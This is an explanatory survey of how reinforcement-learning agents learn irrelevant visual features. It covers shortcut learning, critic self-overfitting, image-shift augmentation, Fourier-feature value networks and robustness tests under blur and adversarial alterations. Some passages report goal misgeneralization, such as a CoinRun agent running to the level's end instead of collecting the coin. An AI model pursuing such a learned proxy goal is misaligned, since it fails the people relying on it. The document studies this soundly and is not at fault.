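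With n = 10 and p = 1,000, the cost is 1.26 after training on one level and 0.05 after training on ten, compared with 5 for an agent that does nothing. If the weights start at random values, gradient descent never corrects the part of them that has no effect on the training levels. Starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 add about 0.5 to the cost after ten levels, roughly eleven times the cost with zero starting weights.

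More varied training can rule out weights that rely on the wall. If the wall's signal is reversed on one screen in ten, only the weights (1, 0) predict every screen correctly. Gradient descent still learns mostly from the wall at first, and it corrects the slowest part of the error about 29 times as slowly as the fastest.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent trained on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right end. The agent learned to run to the end and typically ignored a coin in the middle. When the coin's position varied over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level during training, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

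### Predictive features and available features

The wall was assumed to have the stronger signal. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested whether classifiers favour features with stronger signals. They distinguished a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated inputs from two hidden features, a core feature that matched the label 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut feature that had a stronger signal but matched the label no more often.

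Deep networks with ReLU units relied on the shortcut more than the statistically best classifier did. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied on it more than on the core feature, even if it was less predictive. When the shortcut was right 85 per cent of the time and 64 times as strong as the core feature, deeper networks were more biased. The same bias appeared in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. A ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the circle's colour when the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, even if that colour was less predictive.

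Linear networks showed little bias in these experiments because the features sometimes disagreed, which gave a linear network a single best solution that did not depend on the strength of the signals. This is consistent with the example of the ball and the wall, where the features never disagree. The paper also contains a theorem that linear networks have no availability bias. Its measure of bias is how the form of a prediction changes when one feature is rescaled, and a linear network in that set-up has only one form of prediction, so it always scores zero. That prediction still weights equally predictive features by the square of their strength, as in the example.

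Availability also depends on how much computation a feature requires. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on strings of ones and zeros that contained an easy feature, which a single layer could compute, and a harder one, which needed several. The networks preferred the easy feature even when it matched the label 80 per cent of the time and the harder one 90 per cent.

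Their experiments with images suggest that fine detail is not always the easiest thing to extract. They drew coloured, textured shapes in which two features, either colour and shape or shape and texture, predicted the label equally well. After training, a simple classifier could read colour from the networks' features more accurately than shape, and shape more accurately than texture. The order was the same in networks with random weights. The textures were fine-grained enough to tell apart from a 10×10 pixel patch of an image 224 pixels wide.

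The information a classifier can decode from a network's internal representations is only a rough guide to the information the network uses. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output an easy feature and a hard one separately. The networks output both with almost perfect accuracy, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in their internal representations. Similarly, a background could account for most of the variation in an agent's encoder without having a correspondingly large effect on its actions.

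### Where a frequency bias could enter

If a convolutional encoder extracts fine detail more easily than broad areas, a finely patterned wall will produce a stronger signal than a plain one, and gradient descent will give it more influence. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues tested a similar idea on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The type of bird predicted the label 99 per cent of the time, and the background predicted it to varying degrees. When they removed high frequencies from the background but left the bird sharp, networks relied more on the bird.

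That result fits the explanation, but turning the background grey, deleting patches of it and adding noise had the same effect. Noise adds high-frequency energy instead of removing it. All of these changes make the background less informative or harder to read, so the filter may have worked because it removed information rather than because fine detail is especially easy to extract. Removing the background's low frequencies would have helped separate the two explanations, but the group did not include this among its six manipulations.

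Experiments have shown that agents learn irrelevant features that track reward in training, but these experiments did not test whether agents favour the features with the most fine detail. In the image version of the test by Song and colleagues, agents overfitted even though networks of the same design generated the relevant and irrelevant halves, so neither half should have had systematically more fine detail. The idea that frequency affects which irrelevant features an agent learns is therefore an inference from experiments on classifiers.

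The irrelevant features in these environments also lie in different frequency bands. Scoreboard digits are small and sharp, so much of their energy is at high frequencies, as it is for fine background textures. Clouds and large, even areas of colour are mostly low-frequency. A bias toward fine detail might help explain why an agent uses the scoreboard's timer, but it would not explain reliance on a cloud or on the colour of a large area.

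*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, where colour and shape predicted reward equally well. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more arbitrary cause for this apparent preference for colour over shape. They noticed that the game shrank each picture from 512 to 64 pixels wide, which hid the thin line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They removed this difference and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels. Most of the agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the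 gem.

A screen makes yellow from red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either colour channel. On black backgrounds, about as many agents preferred a red line as preferred a green one, though many had no strong preference. The reward didn't determine which channel an agent used, and the choice varied with the random seed.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Classifiers also learn irrelevant features, but an agent may need them to estimate value. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) compares two levels of the game Ninja. The levels' opening screens call for the same action and differ only in details such as the background, which is black in one and blue in the other. An agent trained on 200 levels finished the first in 24 steps and the second in 50.

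Reaching the goal earns 10 points, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the opening screens are worth 10 × 0.99²⁴ ≈ 7.9 and 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 6.1. The character and the obstacles are in the same positions, so the network can only predict the difference from something like the background. Using this irrelevant feature therefore lowers the training error, whereas in the example of the ball and the wall both features gave the same error. A network can memorise such cues for 200 levels, but with an unlimited supply of levels the background would stop predicting a level's length unless the game itself linked the two.

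The policy does not need this information, but it usually shares an encoder with the value estimate. Using separate networks for the two is not enough, because the training signal for the policy is sparse and noisy. In earlier work that Raileanu and Fergus cite, agents with separate networks did much worse even on their training levels. The value error gives an encoder more frequent and less noisy updates, but it can also strengthen the encoder's response to the background. When the target includes the network's own estimates, the encoder may overfit to those as well. Raileanu and Fergus instead train the policy's network to predict the advantage, which is how much more reward an action brings than the agent's usual behaviour. The advantage depends less on how many steps remain.

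Scenery that moves with the agent also causes problems outside side-scrolling games. *A Simple Framework for Generalization in Visual RL under Dynamic Scene Perturbations* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2024) examined agents that control a simulated running cheetah. Saliency maps for the value estimate highlighted the moving ground more than the cheetah, even when training included altered images. This diagnosis relies on saliency maps and, unlike the Sonic study, does not include a test in which the agent learns from the ground alone.

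An agent's own behaviour can create a misleading correlation. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) built a maze in which a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals is correct. Once an agent has learned to take one path after green and the other after purple, its position alone reveals the correct goal, and it no longer needs to remember the signal. They then added ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other.

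Agents trained with PPO, which learns only from the current policy's behaviour, could no longer choose the right goal. DQN, which also learns from stored experience, avoided this failure when it kept 100,000 past steps but got worse with only 10,000. Replacing a fifth of PPO's actions with random ones also prevented the failure, although random actions were not enough in another of the group's environments. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) later found that training with the advantage weakens such correlations.

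None of these maze agents used images or convolution, and *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a similar failure in language agents that learned to choose a tool based on incidental text. Longer training does not necessarily help. More screens of the ball and the wall would correct the network only if the two signals sometimes disagreed, and an agent that always plays the same way may never reach a screen where they do.

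## Experiments on how reward training shapes the encoder

The agents in Sonic and CoinRun did well on their training levels and badly on new ones. An agent can also fail on its training task. A standard precaution is to shift each training image by a few pixels in a random direction. Cetin, Ball and colleagues investigated why such a small change helps so much in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, and traced the failure to high-frequency patterns inside the encoder.

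The experiments mainly used Cheetah Run, a task with a maximum score of 1,000 in which a simulated cheetah has to run fast. The camera stays in a fixed position relative to the cheetah, so learning to cope with shifted images has no obvious benefit. Yet agents trained without shifts made no consistent progress. An agent trained with shifts for only the first 500,000 steps did slightly better than one trained with them throughout. An encoder and policy trained to copy an expert's actions matched the expert without any shifts. The shifts therefore matter early in training, and when the agent learns from reward rather than from an expert's actions.

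### Learning values from random behaviour

The agent in these experiments has a critic, which estimates the total discounted reward that will follow an action, and an actor, which learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. To study the critic alone, the group recorded 15,000 steps of a cheetah moving at random. They trained a critic and its encoder on this fixed set until the error settled, and then trained an actor on the finished critic. Using shifts only while collecting the data, or only while training the actor, had no apparent effect. Using them while training the critic made a large difference:

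| How the critic learned | Final temporal-difference loss | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted images | 0.021 | 86.5 |
| Unshifted images | 0.0021 | 9.2 |
| The simulator's state measurements instead of images | 0.012 | 79.1 |
| Unshifted images, encoder frozen at random weights | 0.023 | 43.6 |
| Unshifted images, encoder frozen after training with shifts | 0.012 | 77.6 |
| Unshifted images, normalised rewards | 18.616 | 38.6 |
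| Unshifted images, ten-step targets | 0.003 | 36.5 |

The best random attempt earned 10.8, so the agent trained with shifts learned to run much better than anything in its data, though it still ran poorly. The agent trained without shifts had a tenth of that agent's loss but earned almost nothing.

The critic trained without shifted images had a low loss because it had learned to predict its own estimates. Suppose a random movement earns a reward of 0.01 and the untrained critic values the next image at 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, and 98 per cent of that comes from the critic's own estimate. Throughout training, this critic's estimates correlated almost perfectly with such targets, but they correlated less well with the rewards that followed than the estimates of the critic trained with shifted images did. Cetin and colleagues call this catastrophic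 self-overfitting.

In the other rows of the table, strengthening the rewards reduced the problem, whether the group normalised them or added up ten real rewards before using the critic's estimate. Freezing the encoder also helped, even with random weights. The group concluded from these results that the failure needs three conditions together: a critic that learns only from temporal-difference targets, a flexible convolutional encoder that trains along with it, and weak or rare rewards.

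The controls are stronger evidence for the role of a trainable encoder than for that of convolution. None of them trains a non-convolutional encoder on pixels, and such an encoder might overfit in the same way. The 43.6 result for random weights also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 20.2.

An agent with a frozen random encoder can also perform poorly for a simpler reason than poor features. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, studied such encoders in Atari video games. Most of a Pong screen never changes, so a random encoder's output varies little compared with its average size. Many units in the next layer then output zero for every screen and cannot learn. Subtracting the average screen raised the number of working units from 3–6 to 59–63 out of 64. The agents then reached a score of 18 out of 21 within 5 million steps, about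 as fast as agents with a trained encoder on ordinary screens. Without the subtraction, none reached that score in 50 million steps. In Breakout, however, agents with a random encoder still scored far below those with a trained one. The evidence comes from only three games and mostly single runs.

### From noisy targets to uneven gradients

Cetin and colleagues explain the failure as a sequence:

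1. The critic starts with random weights, so its first estimates are noise.
2. Random behaviour earns little, so this noise makes up most of each target.
3. The encoder is flexible enough to give the training pictures distinctive features, which let the critic match a different noisy target for each one.
4. The gradients that reach the encoder's output, which show how each feature should change to reduce the error, differ sharply between neighbouring positions.
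5. Repeated updates with these gradients make the features equally uneven.
6. The critic uses the uneven features to fit its targets more closely, and its new estimates become part of later targets.

An encoder's output consists of feature maps, grids that hold the strength of one feature at each position. To measure how uneven a map or its gradient is, the group defined the normalized discontinuity score,

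ND(z) = (1/CHW) Σ D(z)/z²,

where z is the value at one position, C is the number of maps, and H and W are their height and width. D(z) is the squared rate at which z changes across the map, averaged over all directions.

For a single row, D(z) is roughly the squared difference between neighbours. The row +10, −10, +10, −10 has differences of 20, so its score is 400/100 = 4. Adding 100 to every value gives 110, 90, 110, 90, which alternates just as strongly but scores only about 0.04. The score therefore measures unevenness relative to the size of the values, so it is only a rough measure of spatial frequency.

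The gradients had much higher scores without shifts, both on the fixed data and in ordinary training. Lower scores were associated with better performance. Averaging the gradients over successive batches hardly changed the score, so the unevenness persisted at the same positions instead of canceling out as random variation between batches would.

The encoder trained without shifts was also 2.85 times as sensitive to small changes in its input, on average over 128 inputs and four runs. The paper measures sensitivity as the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each feature changes with each pixel. Its formula omits the norm's usual square root. If the calculation also omitted it, the ratio under the usual norm would be about 1.7.

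In another test, the group added checkerboard patterns, which alternate at every position, to the feature maps. The patterns disturbed the unshifted critic's loss far more than the shifted critic's. The unshifted critic's estimates also varied only about a third as much when the action changed (a variance of 0.0044, against 0.0129 for the shifted critic), which gives an actor little to learn from.

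These measurements concern frequency in feature maps and gradients, not in the input image. The Jacobian counts a response to a broad patch of brightness in the same way as a response to a fine pattern. Still, a small example shows how one could lead to the other. Take a kernel with two weights and the row of eight pixels that alternates between 110 and 90. The update to each weight is the sum, over all positions, of the gradient times the pixel under that weight:

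| Gradient at successive positions | Update to left weight | Update to right weight |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1, +1, … | 800 | 800 |
| +1, −1, +1, −1, … | 80 | −80 |

The even gradient moves both weights equally, as in the averaging kernel (½, ½), while the alternating gradient moves them in opposite directions, as in the kernel (½, −½), which keeps only the finest pattern. Uneven gradients could therefore make a layer respond to fine detail. However, a real encoder has several layers, with ReLU units and strides that mix frequencies. The group also did not filter the cheetah images to see which frequencies the encoder used.

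The agent failed in the same environment that supplied its training data, with the scenery unchanged. Its critic relied on differences between images that predicted little except the critic's own estimates. The Sonic agents, by contrast, relied on clouds and scoreboards because these predicted reward in training. An agent that avoids the critic's failure may still learn to rely on the scenery.

### Why random shifts smooth gradients

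A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, so each update sums contributions from all positions. When the gradients at neighbouring positions have opposite signs, the update depends on small differences between neighbouring image patches. Random shifts put a slightly different patch at each position each time the image is used. Contributions that depend on exact position then tend to cancel, leaving those shared across a neighbourhood.

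In the row of eight pixels, if half of the copies in a batch shift sideways by one pixel and the gradients stay the same, the shifted copies contribute −80 and 80 to the two weights under the alternating gradient, which cancels the 80 and −80 from the others. Under the even gradient, every copy still contributes 800 to both weights. This holds only approximately in a real encoder, because strides and image edges interfere and the gradients change with the shift.

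Cetin and colleagues designed a layer called LIX (local signal mixing) to smooth the gradients directly. It replaces each feature with a weighted average of its neighbours, as if the feature map had moved by a random distance of at most S positions in each direction. With a shift of 0.3 along a row, each new feature is 0.7 of one old feature plus 0.3 of the next. Backpropagation splits the gradient in the same proportions, so a gradient that alternates between +1 and −1 shrinks to +0.4 and −0.4, while a uniform gradient keeps its full strength. Averaged over all shifts up to S, an alternating gradient keeps a fraction 1 − S of its strength (for S up to 1), which is half at S = 0.5 and zero at S = 1.

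The adaptive version, A-LIX, raises S when the gradients are more uneven than a set target and lowers it when they are smoother. It uses log(1 + D(z)/z²) in place of D(z)/z², because a few gradients close to zero would otherwise dominate the score. S started at 1 and fell as the agent learned useful behaviour, which fits the finding that agents need shifts mainly early in training.

The group built A-LIX on DrQ-v2 but left out its image shifts, then compared the two agents. On 12 medium-difficulty control tasks, A-LIX averaged 720 points and DrQ-v2 averaged 671. On three tasks with a simulated humanoid, A-LIX averaged 592 and DrQ-v2 averaged 478. Halfway through training on those tasks, A-LIX had averaged 373 and DrQ-v2 144. A-LIX did worse on some tasks, such as Reacher Hard, where it scored 855 and DrQ-v2 scored 935. On 26 Atari games with two hours of play each, A-LIX's mean score was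 75 per cent of a human player's, compared with 70 per cent for SPR, the best earlier method of its kind. Their median scores were almost equal.

Blurring the gradients with a Gaussian filter, whose width also adapted to the score, helped less than ordinary random shifts did, possibly because the blur removed useful information along with the unevenness. Spectral normalization, which limits how strongly a layer can respond to any change in its input, helped in some cases, but also less than shifts. Neither smoother gradients nor lower sensitivity alone reproduces the full effect of the shifts.

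Later systems still use image shifts. *TD-JEPA* (2025) shifts its 64×64-pixel images by up to 2 pixels. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the explanation that temporal-difference learning produces spatially inconsistent gradients, and reports that shifts significantly improved two different algorithms. Its experiment compares performance without measuring gradients, so it does not test the explanation.

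Random shifts can do harm in some environments. Cetin and colleagues assumed that the strips lost at the edge of the image show mostly irrelevant background. Cherepanov and colleagues object that in a platform game, where an agent has to time its jumps, a random shift at every step makes it hard to judge the distance to a cliff. They support this with sample images.

### Evidence against the encoder as the main problem

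In *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that the main fault is in the critic's layers after the encoder. In their view, these layers lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data, because their early targets are poor and keep changing.

In one experiment, an agent used a frozen encoder pretrained on ImageNet, and image shifts still improved its learning by a wide margin. Smoother gradients inside the encoder cannot explain this improvement, because a frozen encoder receives no updates. Shifts also vary the features that the critic receives, which may protect the critic itself.

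This seems to conflict with the result of 77.6 that Cetin and colleagues obtained from a frozen encoder without shifts. But that encoder had already learned, with shifts, from the same cheetah images, whereas the ImageNet encoder had learned from photographs. The agents that Ma and colleagues trained also collected new data as they learned. The two experiments are compatible if shifts help both parts of the network, and the relative benefit to each part depends on how well the encoder already suits the task.

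Ma and colleagues also counted active units, those with an output above zero. Shifts kept the number in the critic close to that of a new network but made little difference in the encoder or the actor. They acknowledge that the count is less reliable for convolutional layers, so it could miss damage in the encoder. In a stronger test, they gave the critic fresh trainable weights without changing its current output. This significantly improved the performance of an agent that had trained for a million steps without shifts, but made no difference to one that had used shifts from the start.

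Both groups found that timing matters. Ma and colleagues could turn off image shifts without harm once the critic had recovered, but turning them on late did not rescue an agent that had started without them. They then applied the same idea to how often an agent should learn from stored experience. In a task with a running four-legged robot, 0.5 updates per step gave a return of 579 and 2 updates per step gave 417. Starting at 0.5 and switching to 2 once the number of active units had levelled off gave 784.

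Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also point to the layers after the encoder. Making every layer of an Atari agent four times as wide made it play worse. Many units in the fully connected layers became almost inactive, but few in the convolutional layers did. Widening only the first fully connected layer, until the network had as many weights as the one widened throughout, reduced performance by nearly the same amount.

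Saliency maps for the widened agents highlighted irrelevant background. Adding more convolutional blocks before the wide layer greatly improved performance, so a better encoder can compensate for a fault that appears in later layers. Averaging each feature map to a single number can also compensate for it. Sokar and Castro attribute this to a smaller and better organised input to the next layer, but the average is the map's zero-frequency component, so the result would also fit an account based on uneven maps. Their experiments examine why larger networks do worse, which may have a different cause from the failure of an ordinary-sized agent without shifts.

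### Function frequency in value networks

A separate debate concerns the function frequency of value estimates, which is distinct from the spatial frequency of images or feature maps. Both sides start from spectral bias but disagree about whether value networks learn too much or too little at high function frequencies.

Li and Pathak (2021), in *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features*, argue that they learn too much. If the noise in the targets changes faster from state to state than the true values do, a network that learns high frequencies slowly will learn the values first. They place a layer in front of the network that turns the input x into

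(sin 2πBx, cos 2πBx, x),

where B is a matrix of trainable weights. Its initial values are random with standard deviation σ. A small σ gives slow waves and a large one gives fast waves.

The effect of σ follows from an approximation for very wide networks, in which the error at each frequency shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt). Here t is training time, η is the learning rate, and λ is a number that depends on the frequency and the network. If ηt = 3, a component with λ = 1 has 5 per cent of its error left and one with λ = 0.1 has 74 per cent. For a simple two-layer network, Li and Pathak also calculate how strongly training on one input changes the output for another at distance d:

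k = (2 − d²/2) · e^(−σ²d²/2).

At d = 1, this is about 1.5 for σ = 0.1 and 0.000006 for σ = 5. A small σ smooths the estimate by spreading each correction to distant inputs, while a large σ keeps corrections local.

With small values of σ, agents that received state measurements learned clearly faster on six of eight control tasks and slightly faster on the other two. They also coped better with noise added to the targets. The new layer worked about as well in the value network alone as in both networks, but gave little benefit in the policy alone. Li and Pathak acknowledge that the method cannot help when the noise and the true values have similar frequencies.

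*Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (Yang, Ajay and Agrawal, 2022) argues that value networks underfit the high-frequency parts of the value function. Its test case has a state between 0 and 1, a reward equal to the state, and two actions that change the state according to random zigzag functions. The reward is simple, but the value function is jagged because small differences between states can grow with each step. If every step doubles the distance between two states, states that start 0.01 apart are 0.32 apart after five steps, and their rewards also differ by 0.32. Counting rewards further into the future therefore adds high frequencies to the value function.

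A four-layer network fitted this function poorly after 400 passes through the data. It did no better when trained on the true values, so noisy targets were not the cause. Tripling its depth did not help either, but training for 2,000 passes did. With Fourier features tuned to include higher frequencies, 400 passes were enough. On a simulated four-legged robot, the Fourier network needed a sixth as many updates to match an ordinary one.

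Li and Pathak thus argue that these layers suppress high frequencies, while Yang and colleagues argue that similar layers add them. Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, compared both designs on control tasks with state measurements as input. They defined a unit's frequency as the number of complete waves it passes through over a set of inputs, which is the range of its input sum divided by 2π. Unless the starting frequency was very high, both designs ended at similar frequencies, much higher than their starting ones. Li and Pathak, by contrast, had reported that the spread of the weights stayed close to its starting value.

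To test generalisation, Mavor-Parker and colleagues added noise to the state measurements after training. On the four-legged robot, the Fourier network did better than an ordinary ReLU network when there was little noise. With moderate noise, it scored about 250 and the ReLU network about 400. Across eight tasks, the noise changed the Fourier features about five times as much as the ReLU features. Weight decay, which discourages high frequencies, made both kinds of network more robust. When both used it, the ReLU networks did as well as the Fourier networks or better under noise on every task.

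These results are evidence against the idea that Fourier features work by keeping the network's function smooth. They do not explain why Li and Pathak's agents tolerated noisy targets, since Mavor-Parker and colleagues added noise to the inputs instead. Yang and colleagues offer a possible reason. Corrections in their network are local, so an error at one state has less effect on the estimates for others. Such a network could fit noise and still learn stably.

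The best frequency may also depend on the task. *Beyond ReLU* (2025) replaced the usual inputs with Chebyshev polynomials, which oscillate faster as their degree rises. In a pole-balancing task, degree 4 worked well and degree 8 collapsed, but degree 8 did best at swinging up a two-link arm. The paper attributes degree 8's collapse in the first task to noise in the targets, and its success in the second to a more complex value function. This is plausible, but the tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence for it.

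Policies that copy demonstrations don't train on targets they generate themselves, so learning higher-frequency functions can help them without letting them fit their own guesses. In *Fourier Features Let Agents Learn High Precision Policies with Imitation Learning*, Fourier features made networks that take coordinates as input less sensitive to low-frequency changes and more sensitive to high-frequency ones, even before training.

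Both Fourier methods also have image versions, which their designers added to agents that already used image augmentation. Li and Pathak report large gains in learning speed on four tasks, while Yang and colleagues found similar returns with less variation between runs. In both, the new layer computes waves from the red, green and blue values of one pixel at a time. It never compares neighbouring pixels, so its frequency describes how quickly the features change with colour, not how finely the picture varies across space. A slight change in the colour of a plain wall could alter these features everywhere without adding any fine detail to the wall.

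## Tests of trained agents on altered images

The simplest way to find out whether a trained agent depends on fine detail is to alter the images it receives, without changing the game, and compare the scores. Korkmaz (2023) did this in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* with agents that had learned five Atari games by temporal-difference learning, and sorted the alterations by the part of the frequency spectrum they mainly affect.

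### Blur and brightness in Atari games

To test high frequencies, Korkmaz used a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels in a square around it. The square was 3 pixels wide in Pong and James Bond and 5 pixels wide in the other three games. To test low frequencies, Korkmaz changed the brightness and contrast of the whole screen. The table gives average scores over ten runs. The loss is the drop in score divided by the difference between the agent's ordinary score and the lowest score for the game.

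| Game | Score with blur | Score with changed brightness and contrast | Loss with blur | Loss with changed brightness and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 18 | 17 | 98% | 97% |
| James Bond | 190 | 45 | 64% | 91% |
| Pong | −21 | −21 | 100% | 100% |
| River Raid | 820 | 744 | 95% | 95% |
| Time Pilot | 3,880 | 3,180 | 59% | 66% |

A score of −21 in Pong means the agent lost every point. A three-pixel blur lowered the score to this level, as the high-frequency explanation would predict, but so did the change in brightness and contrast. In the other games, the agents scored lower with changed brightness and contrast than with blur, though the difference was clear only in James Bond.

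The comparison is rough because the two alterations were not equally large. Korkmaz estimated how different the altered screens would look to a person, using a measure based on the features of a trained image network. By that measure, the blur was the larger change in Bank Heist, James Bond and Time Pilot, but the brightness and contrast change did at least as much harm. In Pong, the blur was about a sixth as large as the brightness and contrast change (0.035 against 0.219) and did the same harm.

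A change in contrast is also not purely low-frequency. Korkmaz computed each new pixel value as

new value = α · old value + β.

Adding β changes only the average brightness, while multiplying by α scales every frequency by the same factor. In Pong, α was 1.7 and β was 40. For the row of eight pixels that alternates between 110 and 90, these values raise the average from 100 to 210 and the amplitude of the alternation from 10 to 17. In River Raid, α was 2.4 and β was −275, which makes every pixel value below about 115 (on a scale up to 255) negative. If the program then shows those pixels as black, dark objects may become invisible against a dark background.

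Other alterations suggest that these agents were fragile in general. Shifting the Pong screen by two pixels along one axis and one pixel along the other also brought the score to −21. Shifting the James Bond screen by a single pixel brought the score to 70, compared with 190 under blur. Apart from the effect of thin strips at the border, these shifts leave the strength of every frequency unchanged. Because the agents also failed when the image shifted or changed brightness, their failure under blur is only weak evidence that they depend especially on high frequencies.

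### What a blur takes away

Even if blur had harmed the agents' performance more than any other alteration, the reason would be unclear. Blur removes irrelevant grain from the background, but it also weakens or erases small objects that the agent needs to see. If an agent fails because the ball has disappeared, the failure isn't evidence of high-frequency bias, since a person would fail too.

Median filters are especially likely to erase small objects. A ball two pixels wide and two high fills at most four of the nine pixels in any three-by-three square, so a median filter of that size always outputs the background colour and the ball disappears. A long bar of the same width survives except at its ends, because it fills six of the nine pixels in the square around each of its other points. A filter like this could delete the ball in Pong and leave both paddles on the screen, which would explain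 a score of −21 without assuming that the agent relies on texture.

A median filter is a poor low-pass filter. Korkmaz treats the various kinds of blur as occupying the same frequency band, but a row of pixels that alternates between 110 and 90 is a counterexample. Any three neighbouring pixels in that row contain the middle pixel's value once and the other value twice, so a three-pixel median turns every 110 into a 90 and every 90 into a 110. The alternation keeps its full strength, although it is the highest frequency the row can hold. A three-pixel average would cut it to a third. Scores under median blur therefore measure how well an agent performs without small isolated details, which overlap with high frequencies but are not the same thing.

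Korkmaz also tested agents from two methods of adversarial training, which penalise an agent if tiny changes to the pixels could change its preferred action. In Bank Heist, an agent from one of these methods lost 0.3 per cent of its score under the five-pixel blur, while the ordinary agent lost 98 per cent. The blurred screens therefore still held enough information for the adversarially trained agent to play almost as well as usual, and the ordinary agent failed because of how it used the picture. It may have relied on the missing detail, or the blurred screens may have been too unfamiliar for it. The scores are not enough to distinguish these two causes.

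An agent from the second method lost 98.5 per cent in Bank Heist, so adversarial training does not by itself protect against blur. In Pong, the two adversarially trained agents lost 81 and 90 per cent, so it is unclear how much of the ordinary agent's total loss came from a missing ball.

### Sensitivity after adversarial training

In an earlier study, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) computed the smallest change to a screen that would make an agent prefer a different action, rather than choosing an alteration and measuring its effect. The change to each pixel had to be less than 1/255 of the brightness range. The Fourier spectrum of such a change indicates the frequencies to which the agent is most sensitive.

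Korkmaz compared ordinary and adversarially trained agents in Road Runner, Bank Heist and Freeway, and added up the energy of these minimal changes at each frequency. In all three games, the changes for the adversarially trained agents had more of their energy at low frequencies. The training had shifted the agents' sensitivity toward lower frequencies rather than simply reducing it.

Korkmaz's 2023 tests support the same conclusion. Adding between about 3 and 20 to every pixel's brightness ruined the performance of an adversarially trained agent but hardly affected an ordinary one. Adding a constant changes only the zero-frequency component (unless some pixels reach the maximum), so this result is much easier to attribute to a particular frequency than the results for blur or contrast. It also matches the trade-off that Yin and colleagues found in classifiers.

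The comparison is better evidence of what training can change than of what ordinary agents use. The ordinary agents were more sensitive to high frequencies than the adversarially trained ones, but that doesn't establish that they were more sensitive than the game required. Sensitivity is also only a rough indication of how much an agent relies on high frequencies, as it was for the classifiers that Ortega Caro and colleagues examined.

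Korkmaz also mapped which parts of the screen the agents were sensitive to. The method set one pixel at a time to zero and used the agent's value estimates for the unaltered image to measure how much worse its new preferred action was than its original one. In Road Runner, the ordinary agent's most sensitive pixels were in a part of the screen its character cannot reach. In Bank Heist, they included the fuel gauge, which is relevant because the player loses a life when the fuel runs out. These maps cannot show which frequencies matter, because changing a single pixel affects all frequencies equally.

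### Texture and shape in simulated houses

Atari screens are mostly flat shapes on plain backgrounds, so they offer little texture to depend on. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) used richer images in *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*. Their agents start at a random place in a simulated house, move through it and answer a question, such as which room the chessboard is in. The researchers altered either the surface textures or the three-dimensional shapes of objects along the way, choosing each alteration by computation to mislead the agent as much as possible. Neither kind of alteration could change any pixel in the agent's view by more than 32 on the 255-point scale.

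When the agent started 30 steps from its target, it answered 44.19 per cent of questions correctly in the unaltered house. Altered shapes reduced this to 27.14 per cent and altered textures to 4.26 per cent. Agents that started 50 steps away normally finished 1.86 units closer to the target, but only 0.10 units closer when the researchers altered textures to make them stop early.

People showed the opposite pattern. Ten people looked at each of 60 pictures of altered objects and chose the right category 83.3 per cent of the time when the texture had changed, but 32.7 per cent when the shape had changed. Liu and colleagues connect this difference to the texture bias that Geirhos and colleagues reported in classifiers.

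Although both alterations had the same limit per pixel, a new texture can change every pixel on an object's surface, while a new shape mostly affects pixels near outlines and folds. The texture alterations could therefore probably do more to reduce the agent's accuracy. However, the altered shapes were conspicuous enough that people failed to name the objects about two times in three, and the agent still kept about 60 per cent of its accuracy. The comparison with people is also uneven, because they named objects in single pictures while the agent answered questions about a house.

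The results suggest that the agent is sensitive to texture, but texture in this experiment included colour. After the alteration, the agent called a white mirror black and a brown cabinet yellow. Changes in colour could cause such errors without any change in fine detail. Fine detail may also have played a part, though the evidence is weak. The alterations did less harm when the researchers saved the scenes to files and displayed them with the simulator's own graphics program. Liu and colleagues suggest that JPEG compression, which discards mostly fine detail, may be one cause, along with differences between the two graphics programs and the limits of the method that computed the alterations.

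### One visual factor at a time

Cherepanov and colleagues built KAGE-Bench to change one property of a picture at a time, so that an agent's failure can be traced to that property. The task is always to move a character to the right through a two-dimensional platform game, over steps of varying height, for 500 time steps. The agent receives one colour picture of 128×128 pixels at a time, with no memory of earlier ones, and can move left, move right or jump. It gains reward for covering new ground and loses reward for jumping, for standing still and as time passes. An attempt succeeds if the character travels at least 490 units, and a perfect run covers about 500.

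The benchmark has 34 pairs of settings. Each pair has one version of the game for training and another for testing, and the two differ in a single visual factor. The pairs fall into six groups: the character's appearance, the background, distracting objects, lighting effects, filters over the whole picture, and the colour of the platforms. For each pair, Cherepanov and colleagues used PPO to train ten agents with convolutional encoders, each from a different random seed and for 25 million steps.

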